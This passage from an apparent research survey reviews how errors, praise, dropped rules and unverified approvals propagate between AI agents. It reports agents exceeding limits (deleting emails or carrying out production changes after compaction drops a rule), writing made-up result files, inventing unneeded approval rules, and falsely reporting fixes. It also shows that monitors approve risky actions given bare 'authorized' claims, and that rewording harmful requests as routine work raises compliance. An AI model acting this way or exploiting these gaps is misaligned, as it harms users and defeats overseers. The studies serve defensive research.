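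Rewriting seems to work better on tool descriptions than on the hostile clinical notes that Huang and colleagues tested, probably because a paraphrase can drop "the most effective function" without losing any detail about the tool, whereas some of the hostile notes had replaced medical facts that no rewrite could restore. But Sneh and colleagues judged the defence by how evenly the agent then spread its choices across the five tools, and an even spread is a good result only if the tools are equally useful. If one tool is better, a paraphrase that removes its advantages along with its praise would also produce an even spread.

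The researchers also tried to detect promotional descriptions by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. This failed because the manipulated descriptions were about as predictable as the originals, and on average slightly more so. They were also usually much longer, and length and perplexity together separated the two groups fairly well. However, a filter based on length could also penalise an honest provider who explains a tool's inputs in detail.

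## How do mistaken descriptions become wrong actions?

Praise can change an agent's choice while every fact in the message stays correct. Many intermediate outputs also contain plain mistakes, and the downstream agent reads them in the same form as everything else. Suppose a resident asks a household robot to put the milk in the fridge, and a vision model gives the robot's planner this invented scene graph:

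```
objects:    milk_1     {portable: true}
            counter_1  {}
            fridge_1   {is_open: false}
relations:  milk_1     on   counter_1
```

The only mistake is that the graph doesn't list the fridge as something that can be opened. The planner proposes opening the fridge, putting the milk inside and closing the door. A checking program compares this plan with the graph and rejects it because nothing there allows the fridge to be opened. The planner then proposes picking up the milk and placing it on top of the fridge. The checker accepts both steps, the robot carries them out without an error, and the milk gets warm.

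### Plans that run and still fail

*SCOPE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on scene graphs with faults of this kind. A language model generated 100 scene graphs, many with missing attributes or contradictions, and 300 instructions for them. Every planning method received the same graphs. Software checked whether each plan could run, and a language model graded the result from 0 to 4, with only a 4 counting as success.

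| Method | Plans that ran | Plans that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes the plan in one pass | 29.67% | 27.00% |
| A language model writes a planning program | 36.67% | 6.33% |
| The same, with text-validation feedback and retries | 61.33% | 23.00% |
| A language model translates the task for a classical planner | 48.00% | 41.67% |
| A language model splits the task, and a classical planner solves each part | 67.00% | 46.33% |
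| SCOPE, which also repairs the graph | 92.67% | 70.67% |

When the language model wrote the plan in one pass, almost every plan that ran also succeeded. With feedback and retries, 184 plans ran but only 69 succeeded. Strict grading explains little of this gap. The average grade with feedback and retries was 1.24, so the plans that ran without earning a 4 averaged at most about 0.8.

Li, Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to the feedback, which filters out invalid actions but leaves the errors in the graph. The feedback can't fully explain the gap, because the planning program already had a gap of 30 percentage points without retries. Retrying also more than tripled the program's success rate.

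A plan can run and still be wrong because the check tests only whether each action is possible. Placing milk on a fridge, for example, is possible, but the check doesn't compare the result with the instruction. It also relies on the graph's description of the kitchen.

SCOPE handles a blocked plan by identifying the missing attribute and adding it to the graph. It was built to produce training data, where the graph defines the world and adding an attribute makes it true. A robot that added attributes this way in a real kitchen would be guessing, and could pull on a false drawer front.

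Plans that run without errors but miss the goal are common enough to justify a separate check. *GraphThink* (Li, Cheng et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put lettuce on the table where the microwave is. The plan sends the robot to a countertop instead, and no action fails. The system therefore compares the plan with an updated scene graph after each subtask, as well as after errors. In unfamiliar rooms it completed 68.72% of tasks, compared with 64.25% without the checks after subtasks and 64.10% without replanning after errors, so the two helped about equally.

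### Which mistakes does the robot notice?

A robot usually discovers when the graph lists an object that doesn't exist. If the graph puts a cup on an empty shelf, the robot reaches for the cup and gets an error. When the graph omits a real object, the robot gets no such error because it has no reason to look for the object. Mokhtari and colleagues' first prompt produced false denials, which are a worse form of this mistake because they also discourage a second look.

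A robot can sometimes discover that a relation is wrong when it acts on it. The planner in *Integrated Exploration and Sequential Manipulation on Scene Graph with LLM-based Situated Replanning* (2026) expects an apple on a table, finds none there, and estimates a new location. But if the wrong relation concerns the destination, as with the lettuce, the robot can finish the task without observing anything that contradicts it.

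A mistaken description of the current state can end a task early. In examples from *ESCA* (2025), GPT-4o, working with an object detector, wrongly treated the goal as already reached and stopped. The robot therefore made no further observations that might have corrected the mistake.

Invented objects, the mistakes that become apparent, seem to be rarer than missed ones. *Dive into the Scene* (2026) tested two vision-language models on navigation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed objects in 46.6% of samples and invented them in 2.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed them in 23.8% and invented them in 4.6%. The models also attached an attribute to the wrong object in 40.1% and 57.8% of samples, respectively. Neither model is current, so the balance between omissions and inventions is more informative than the exact rates.

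### Planners that cannot say no

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined what a planner does when the scene description lacks something the task needs. It tested 12 language models on 2,574 prompts from two simulated household environments. Each model read an instruction and a text description of the scene, then wrote a formal goal for the robot, such as "book inside carton".

The researchers created mismatches in four ways: they added an object to the instruction that was not in the scene, removed a needed object from the scene, replaced the scene's object names with synonyms, or replaced its objects with those of an unrelated scene. The table gives results for VirtualHome, the harder environment, as the share of objects in the models' goals that did not exist in the scene.

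| Model | Original | Object added to instruction | Needed object removed | Synonyms | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 17.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% |

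Some of these counts are harsh. In one example, the instruction told the robot not to bump into a printer that wasn't there, and the model wrote "not touching printer". The metric counts this as a hallucination, though the model only followed the instruction. The synonym test also counted an error when a model wrote "bucket" for an object listed as a "pail". That mismatch would break a program that needs exact names, but the model had identified the right object.

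Errors in the unrelated scenes are harder to excuse, because those scenes contained none of the objects the task needed. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that models lack the ability to refuse an impossible task. Telling the models which objects they had invented helped some of them. It lowered Llama 3 8B's rate from 38.5% to 17.2%, but Gemma 2 9B's only from 52.6% to 38.2%. Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with its reasoning switched off, at 18.4%.

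A model can also set a bad goal without inventing objects. Asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, a model turned on the shower. Another model, asked to pick up a cat, noted that there was no cat and decided to pick up some clothes instead. A robot could carry out both plans, just as it could put the milk on the fridge.

The study counts an empty plan as correct when a needed object is missing. But in a real pipeline, the washing machine may be in the room and missing only from the description. The planner receives the same text either way. Looking again would be better in both cases, but the test didn't offer that option. The test also stopped at the written goal, so it doesn't show how many of these mistakes a robot would have caught while acting.

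### Errors across several modules

Mistakes accumulate when each module relies on the one before it. *AppCopilot* (2025), on agents that operate phones, states the usual rule that the accuracy of a single step approaches the product of the modules' accuracies:

> accuracy of one step ≈ accuracy of module 1 × accuracy of module 2 × …

If each step depends on three modules that are each right 95% of the time, about 86% of steps will be correct, and a ten-step task will go perfectly about 21% of the time. These figures assume that the modules err independently and that nothing later corrects a mistake, so they are too low for an agent that can look again.

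Testing each module separately can hide this accumulation. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 language models on one planning job at a time, with correct data supplied for the other jobs. It gave separate scores for whether a plan could run and whether it reached the goal, the distinction that later revealed the gap in the SCOPE tests. Even with correct inputs, 19.5% of plans lacked a necessary step, such as opening a closed container before taking something out. So a wrong description isn't always the reason a task fails.

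An early study of surveillance video showed how much accuracy a pipeline could lose at the captioning stage. In *Garbage in, garbage out*, Simmons and Vasa (2023) asked GPT-4 to sort 168 videos into 13 kinds of crime and a "normal" category, using only written descriptions. GPT-4 chose the right category for 58.7% of the videos when a person wrote the captions, 11.4% and 10.2% when two vision models wrote them, and 7.1%, the same as guessing, when the descriptions came from an object tracker.

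One machine caption read "a man is sitting on the ground next to a car" without indicating whose car it was, so GPT-4 couldn't distinguish a repair from a theft. Another added made-up details and a mood of "enjoyment and camaraderie". The tracker gave new numbers to people it had already numbered, which made it impossible to follow who did what.

The human captions had an unfair advantage because one of the researchers wrote them knowing which crime each video showed. He tried to be objective, but in a busy scene he had to choose which actions to mention. The 58.7% is therefore closer to what a very well-informed captioner could achieve than to a fair human baseline.

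Captioning has improved a lot since then. Mokhtari and colleagues' 2026 system, working from text, reviewed violent video about as well as a model that watched the clips. Its task was to decide whether a clip needs attention, which is easier than naming one of 13 crimes. Models still have difficulty building detailed scene graphs. In *LookPlanGraph*, Onishchenko, Kovalev and Panov (2025) found that GPT-4o built a completely correct graph from an image in 44% of cases in one simulator and 59% in another. It tended to undercount repeated objects, and a vision model in their tests might list three apples where there were eight.

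### The same tool error, delivered differently

When a tool returns an error message, the agent has to decide whether to repeat the call, change it or stop. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters to see whether this decision depends on where in the conversation the message appears.

In some conversations in the first study, the error stayed in the tool's own message. In others, the failed call was removed and a note attached to the user's request restated the error. Either version could include a sentence of advice, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." When the tool's message reported a temporary fault without advice, five of the first six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. With the note, also without advice, the same five almost always did the right thing after errors they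 could recover from.

Removing the failed call had a serious side effect in Llama models, which then rarely stopped when a tool refused access. Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases when the conversation was left unchanged, but in only 2% when the failed call was removed and the note was attached to the last message. It stopped in 100% when the failed call was kept and the same note was placed in a new user turn. Stronger wording did not help the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which never stopped in 60 attempts even when the note included "Do not call any tool again". It stopped in 59 of 60 when a new user message followed the failure.

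The new turn is not a better format for every model. Without the two Llama models, the average difference between keeping the failed call and removing it was close to zero. Because the advice named the right action, the tests with advice measure how well a model follows advice, not whether it could diagnose the fault alone.

Woo and colleagues then built the new-turn format into the software that runs the models. The software had to detect and classify errors itself. On ToolMaze, a public test with faulty tools, it raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on another test, Loud/Quiet. Imperfect detection probably limited the gain on ToolMaze, because the software gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the explicit errors there. It gave the wrong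 advice for 3.9%. Outside a test, wrong advice could lead an agent to repeat a payment that had already gone through and charge the customer twice.

In a small trial, a data service denied a coding agent access to data the agent needed for a file. With the new format, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. Without it, the agent wrote a file of made-up results in two of six runs with one model and three of six with another. A second agent reading such a file would find made-up data instead of an error message.

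### One false passage in a group

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested whether multiple agents correct each other's mistakes. All the agents followed the same rules and none was told to deceive, but some read a false passage first.

One study used 1,142 questions on common sense, moral judgement and general knowledge. A language model wrote a false passage for each question, then rewrote it in eight styles, including clickbait, propaganda and conspiracy theory. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Irrelevant passages usually changed accuracy by at most 6 points.

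No style changed the odds of an error by more than about a third compared with a plain statement of the same false fact. Most of the harm came from the false claim itself. This doesn't show that loaded wording is harmless when the facts are true, because every style was tested with a false claim.

In the group tests, one, two or all three copies of a model read the false passage, and then the three debated each question for up to five turns. For comparison, three copies with the same exposure answered separately, and the majority answer was used. When one copy was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than voting without discussion. On the moral questions, debate was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points when it ended in a vote. The group seemed to resist the false passage because the two copies that hadn't read it outvoted the one that had, and discussion gave the misinformed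 copy a chance to persuade them.

When most of the agents were misinformed, discussion beat separate voting on all the tasks for two of the models, by up to 24 points, but only on some tasks for Llama 3.3. Even so, a debate among three misinformed agents was less accurate than a single agent that had read nothing false.

The misinformed agent's answer spread because that agent disagreed with others more often, and because of when it spoke. When another agent disagreed with it, that agent was no more likely to adopt its answer than it was to adopt an uninformed agent's answer in a similar disagreement. Others adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last in each round, and in at most 17% when it spoke first. The order of messages in a pipeline could therefore determine whether a mistake spreads.

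When all three agents had read the false passage and decided by vote, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy. The warning did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. Adding a verifier agent, which listed unsupported claims before the vote, never raised accuracy. The debates used only passages that two other models had judged misleading, so ordinary mistakes would probably do less harm.

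### When does an agent correct the error?

An agent can correct a mistaken description only if it observes something that contradicts the description. Onishchenko and colleagues gave robots scene graphs made before some of the objects had moved, so that half the tasks started from outdated locations. Planners that relied on the old graph completed fewer than half the tasks. A planner that looked at each place and used a vision model to update the graph completed 60% with Llama 3.2 and 52% with GPT-4o in the VirtualHome simulator. The vision model's updates could also be wrong. With perfect updates, the same planner completed 92% with Llama 3.2 and 86% with GPT-4o.

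An agent may also receive the right observation and ignore it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 cases from a text-based household simulator in which an agent's reasoning neglected what it had just read. In one example, an agent observed a knife on a table and then went to search for a knife. The researchers measured agents' beliefs from the probabilities they gave to "yes" and "no" when asked about the scene. After acting, the agents held a strong but wrong expectation of the result, and the observation barely weakened it. Adding a description of the true state corrected the belief and raised the success rate.

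Wang, Leong and colleagues then had agents write down what they expected, compare it with the observation and update a written summary. Success rates rose for every method they tried, though often only slightly for the largest model, DeepSeek V3.2. For example, with a standard method that alternates reasoning and action, its success rate in unfamiliar rooms of the same simulator rose from 47.6% to 49.8%.

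How a record describes an error also affects whether the next agent corrects it. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents at 319 points where they had entered a wrong value in a planning task. Another model, GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, then took over from an edited record. The new agent got 66% of the remaining items right when a note identified the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note was empty. When the researchers rewrote the record so that the earlier agent seemed to have entered the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%. Both edits included the correct value, but the rewritten record gave the new agent no reason to fix anything.

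A second experiment changed both the database and the message about it. After an agent tried to save something, the message reported either success or failure. The table shows the share of whole tasks the next agent completed.

| State of the database | Message reports failure | Message reports success |
|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 45% | 28% |
| The change is there | 38% | 49% |

False reports of success did the most damage. The researchers created these mismatches between report and result, but they also arose naturally in the planning task. Of the 1,074 episodes that agents declared finished, 393 contained a wrong value that the tool's reply had confirmed as set.

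Deleting a mistake from the record can still be right if the mistake changed nothing outside it. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents in a virtual world kept notes on what they had learned. One wrote that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers erased this belief from its notes, the agent built taller towers. The false belief was a rule about how to act, so erasing it left nothing else to repair, whereas a wrong value in a database stays there after the record of it is cleaned.

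## How does a requirement lose its force in a summary?

Removing a false belief from an agent's notes or a seller's praise from a tool listing can help the agent. But some judgements in a record are findings that the next agent needs, and a summary can weaken them without deleting them.

Sun and colleagues distinguish information that a handoff still mentions from information that still restricts what the next agent does. In their example, a document needs a security approval before it goes to an outside company, but the handoff describes the missing approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The downstream agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway. A check for missing facts could easily pass this handoff, because it still mentions that the approval is missing.

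The experiment had 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. In each episode, one model call identified the blocker from the full record, a second wrote a handoff, and a third chose an action from a fixed list without seeing the full policy. The first call was right every time, so later failures came from the handoff or from how the third call used it. Each blocker's original record had the four fields described earlier: the stop, the prerequisite, the owner who can supply it, and the fallback.

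The researchers then wrote handoffs under different kinds of pressure. The table shows how often the handoffs weakened the blocker and how often the downstream agent chose a forbidden action.

| Handoff | Blocker weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Original record passed on unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Unresolved approval left for a later owner | 76.7% | 60.8% |
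| Risk repeatedly described as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Blocker folded into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Similar past case cited | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compressed, but with the record's fields kept | 27.8% | 0% |

### Why do the two measures rank differently?

Compression over several steps weakened the most blockers, but leaving the approval to a later owner led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. Part of the reason is that Sun and colleagues count a blocker as weakened if the handoff either turns it into a caveat or omits necessary parts, such as the fallback. Compression mostly caused omissions, losing the owner in 88.9% of handoffs and the stop in 86.1%. Omitting the reason to stop may not give an agent a reason to go ahead.

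Deferral can supply that reason. In one of the study's examples, the handoff leaves an old note that looks like authorisation and passes on a duty to check approval without saying who must do it. The agent then seems to have permission and only a vague obligation to check. This explanation fits the examples, but the study didn't test it separately. The gap between the two conditions' rates is also only approximate, because they came from different groups of episodes, 72 for compression and 120 for deferral.

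The downstream agent's instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative, and to stop for an explicit blocker but not for a caveat, also raised the rate of forbidden actions. An agent that read "formality" and sent the document was therefore following its instructions. Rates also varied widely between models. Across all conditions, including the unchanged records, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning did so in 58.3% of episodes.

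### Repairing the record or checking the action

Sun and colleagues tested two remedies on the same 64 handoffs, nearly all of which were damaged, and ran each handoff twice. Without a remedy, the downstream agent recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. When the researchers restored all four fields, the agent recognised the blocker in 99.2% of runs and never chose a forbidden action.

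The stop label had the largest effect. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding it alone reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing prerequisite left them at 73.4%. Most agents went ahead when they read that an approval was missing without a clear statement that this forbade the action. The harm here came from losing a judgement, so a filter that kept only descriptive facts would have removed the one label that prevented it. The full repair also changed the handoff's recommended action to the safe one, so its result is probably the most that restoring a record can achieve.

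The second remedy told the downstream agent to check for authorisation before acting, and left the handoffs unchanged. A mild version reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%, and a strict version reduced them to zero, but 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged. A test of only the agent's final action would therefore rate the two remedies about equally. The difference would matter if another agent later read the same handoff without the instruction to check, but the study didn't test this.

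### What compaction does to a rule

The pressure in those handoffs was deliberate, but compaction can remove a rule without it, when the agent is only shortening its history so it can continue. Chen (2026) tested this in *Governance Decay* with nine scenarios. Each begins with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, continues with ordinary work and ends with a request to break the rule. The rule appears in the conversation rather than the system message, which some frameworks protect from compaction.

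None of the seven models broke the rule when it was in view. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Models never given the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so on average compaction cancelled almost two thirds of the rule's effect. In 81 runs that Chen examined more closely, no agent broke a rule its summary had kept, and 40% broke a rule the summary had dropped.

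Chen also had models act on each other's summaries. The table shows violation rates for five company rules, with 15 runs per cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke few rules when it worked from its own summaries, but more than half when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen concludes that the model writing the summary causes the failure, not the agent acting on it. The first row shows that the acting model matters too, since Claude broke far fewer rules than DeepSeek after reading DeepSeek's summaries, although even a cautious agent can't follow a spending limit it has never seen.

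Compaction raised violations of company rules, such as a $100 limit on purchases, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of widely shared safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, by 6 points. Models have learned many of these norms in training, whereas the company's rules exist only in the text being compacted. A test that uses only obviously dangerous requests would therefore miss most of the problem.

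When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Shortening a history could itself be risky, or a short summary could just be more likely to leave out the rule. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by giving five models the full history, a shortened history that kept the rules, or a shortened history without them. Agents crossed a forbidden boundary in 87% of runs without the rules and in 0% of runs in each of the other two conditions.

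In one task, an agent has to restore a failed production service. The shortened history includes the goal and an earlier version of the software the agent could return to, but omits the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval. The agent was supposed only to prepare the change, but it carried it out. The 87% comes from four tasks the researchers chose because violations were common in them. Across all ten tasks in that part of the study, the violation rate without the rules was 62%, and restoring the rules reduced it to zero.

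Ying and colleagues also varied whether the agent had a tool that could carry out the forbidden action. In six other tasks, agents without the rules took that action in 55% of runs when they had the tool and in none when they didn't. The zero follows from how the researchers defined a violation, which had to change something outside the agent. Still, taking away the tool prevents the action even when a summary omits the rule. The study doesn't show how often real summaries omit rules, because the researchers removed them on purpose.

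### Which instructions disappear in practice?

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a model write the summaries itself. Their experiment follows a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. A user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, a user message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

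The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and deletions occurred in 2 of them. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction, a rate of 37%, which is close to Chen's 40%. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the total number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the task. In the session that the researchers describe in detail, the summary had changed "suggest deletions" to deleting promotional emails and spam, and repeating the instruction did not correct that description.

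In a larger test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues put 15 different instructions into long histories of chats, tool use and research. The summaries kept 17% of them on average. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 recorded sessions of real work between programmers and a coding agent. They identified 269 instructions that were still in force when compaction happened, and the next summary kept 81% of them.

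The gap between 17% and 81% probably has several causes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues usually stated each instruction once, at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens, and built some of those histories by joining unrelated conversations. They also used mostly open models to write the summaries. The real sessions had one continuing project and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But when Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested 126 instructions that people had written in real software issues, no method kept more than 28.6% of them, so artificial histories can't be the whole explanation.

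Salle and colleagues also found that summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can also recover many requirements for what to build by rereading its own files, whereas an instruction such as "don't touch the login page" may exist only in the conversation.

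The losses build up over repeated compactions. In another test, agents had to recreate a program under three rules against cheating: no copying, no internet access and no building on the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the models were instructed to include constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. A model that writes a summary from an earlier summary can't restore a rule missing from the earlier one.

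These losses would not show up in task scores. Compacting earlier, and so more often, made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But compaction can also make agents fail at the task. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took long tasks that agents had completed and restarted them from a compacted history. Claude Opus 5, the best model, then completed 68.5%, and the average was 56.7%. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since an agent that succeeds once can fail on a second attempt even with its full history.

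Salle and colleagues also tested whether agents break the rules that a summary drops, but their answer is much less certain than Chen's. In the real sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that later became relevant, compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept. In the programming test, they broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases and a kept rule in 0.3%. Both differences could be due to chance. When Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it usually did so before its first compaction, so compaction can't explain most of its violations.

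These findings are compatible with the larger effects in the controlled studies. Chen always followed the compaction with a request to break the rule, while half of the dropped instructions in the real sessions never came up again. The controlled studies therefore measure the risk when a lost rule becomes relevant, and how often that happens in ordinary work is still uncertain.

### Findings and limits that get lost between agents

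Losing a finding can make the next agent either more permissive or stricter. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, tested agents that check bank customers. In one task, an agent discovers that a company has a hidden owner. If the handoff omits the owner, the deciding agent doesn't check that person. In another, a customer shares a name with a politically exposed person (someone in a prominent public role whom banks check more closely) but has a different date of birth and nationality. If the handoff omits the mismatch, the deciding agent escalates an innocent customer's case.

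When findings had to pass through two handoffs, Qwen2.5-32B lost 9 of 16 in a fixed sequence of agents and 22 of 26 when one agent coordinated several others. The newer gpt-4.1-mini lost 1 of 30 and 1 of 18 in the same two setups. A single agent handling the whole case lost none, since it made no handoffs. The program that counted losses searched each handoff for particular strings of text, so it may have counted some paraphrases as losses.

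A handoff can also keep a fact but lose the condition attached to it. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied phrases that limit who may see a piece of information, such as "for the scheduler only". They scored how well these phrases survived a handoff, from 0 (lost) to 1 (preserved). The score was about 0.80 for ordinary handoffs and about 0.57 for handoffs limited to 25 words, even though the facts needed for the task survived almost completely in the shorter handoffs.

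The next agent revealed the private information much more often when the original wording was vague. With phrases such as "use discretion", it did so in 73% of cases with GPT-5-mini, 50% with DeepSeek-R1-32B and 38% with Qwen3-32B. With explicit restrictions, the rate was below 15% for all three. Vague wording is a weak way to restrict what an agent discloses, even if it reaches the agent intact.

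### Keeping rules outside the summary

Several of these studies tested the same basic repair, which is to store the rules separately and add them back after each summary. Chen calls this constraint pinning. The pinned rule takes about 47 tokens, and with it none of the seven models broke a rule after compaction. Agents also completed 99% of similar but permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history, so pinning didn't make them refuse too much. Pinning works only for rules that someone can quote, and a later message written to look like an operator's order could still override some pinned rules.

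A program has to find the rules before it can pin them, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a separate extraction step to do this. The step preserved more than 90% of instructions in all three of their settings. Asking the summarising model to pay special attention to constraints was less effective and preserved fewer than 40% in the chat histories.

This repair also depends on extracting the requirements correctly. *Signed but Not Safe* tested handoffs in which a model lists the user's requirements and a program checks the final decision against the list. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B's system a perfect list, the remaining unsafe decisions disappeared. But when two other models wrote their own lists, with no attacker involved, slightly more unsafe decisions got through than with an ordinary structured handoff. Wang, Goyal and colleagues found the same dependence with a list of who may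 see each fact. Private information leaked in none of 48 tests with a correct list and in 44 of 48 with a wrong one.

An agent may also write down restrictions that nobody imposed. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, confirmed such restrictions in 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% by gpt-oss-20b. In one case, an agent's request to publish release notes to the wrong place was refused. The agent summarized the refusal as a general need for approval, and in all four reruns the next agent asked for permission it didn't need. The opposite error, recording an approval nobody gave, can have more serious results.

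The sentence "Some actions need approval" in the system prompt had encouraged the invented restrictions. When Chu replaced it with one explaining where requirements come from, their rate on new tasks fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. The agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. A precise rule may therefore work better than a vague reminder to be careful.

### Completed steps that agents repeat

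The status word "done" should also restrict what the next agent does. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave six models unfinished work from another agent. In one task, the first agent has already changed the delivery address on an order, the handoff records the change as complete, and only a final report remains. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the order and submitted the report. Qwen 3.5 Plus changed the address again and never submitted a report, although it did submit one when it received the end of the original conversation instead of structured notes. DeepSeek V3.2 also repeated the change.

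Such repetition was rare. The researchers examined 19 tasks in which both kinds of handoff clearly recorded the completed change. The six models repeated the change in 2 of 114 attempts when given structured notes, both on the task just described, and never when given the end of the conversation.

Structured notes improved agents' reports more than their actions. Across all the tasks with tools, they raised the share of reports that correctly listed the completed actions from 77.3% to 87.3%. The share of tasks with at most one address change stayed at about 95%, but that count includes changes by the first agent, so it doesn't measure the second agent's behaviour alone. In the 2,172 attempts that followed exactly one earlier change, agents repeated the change 18 times when given structured notes and 11 times when given the end of the conversation, less than 1% in both cases.

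## What do words of approval and certainty do to the next agent?

"Done" and "approved" help the next agent only if somebody did the work or gave the approval. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked 10 announcements in which an agent on their own multi-agent platform said it had fixed a fault in the code. In four cases they couldn't confirm the fix in the file the agent had named. Matching code did exist somewhere on the platform in all four cases, and Lei and Lei couldn't explain one of their own negative verdicts. Even so, an agent that trusted "PASS" and looked for the fix in the named file would often have looked in the wrong place.

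*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested what happens when a message keeps a claim of authorisation but loses the warning that nobody verified it. A monitor model approved or refused 40 risky workplace actions, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard, all of which would be fine with real authorisation. The table shows average approval rates for five of the eleven monitors.

| Monitor | No claim | "Authorized", marked unverified | "Authorized" alone | "Authorized", marked verified |
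|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |

These monitors treated a bare claim almost exactly like a verified one, but otherwise differed a good deal. Qwen2.5 14B approved 8.9% of the actions when the claim came with a warning and 97.5% when it didn't. It already approved 75% when the note made no claim, so most of the increase comes from removing the warning. Qwen2.5 3B instead approved nearly everything when the note said "authorized", even with the warning. The comparison isn't exact, because the note without the warning also omits that the claim came from a planning agent.

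The warning also lowered Llama's approval of harmless requests from 70% to 40%. Hu then ran a full pipeline in which a summariser and a memory module rewrote the note before the monitor read it. Approval of risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%, depending on the monitor, and the monitors no longer refused harmless requests. With a better summariser, the wording about verification remained in 98% of cases, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions.

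### Separating approval from rewording

Many agent systems have a planner, which turns a request into steps, and an executor, which carries them out. If the executor complies with more harmful requests than it would if asked directly, the planner's approval may be the cause, but the planner has usually reworded the request too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, tried to separate these causes. They wrote 30 harmful requests, involving acts such as data theft, fraud and sabotage, and rewrote each as routine business or maintenance work. The table shows how often four executors complied in five conditions.

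| What the executor received | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| Reworded request | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Planner's output for the reworded request | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| The same, with a prompt saying the task was approved | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |
| Planner's output for the original request, with the approval prompt | 31.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% |

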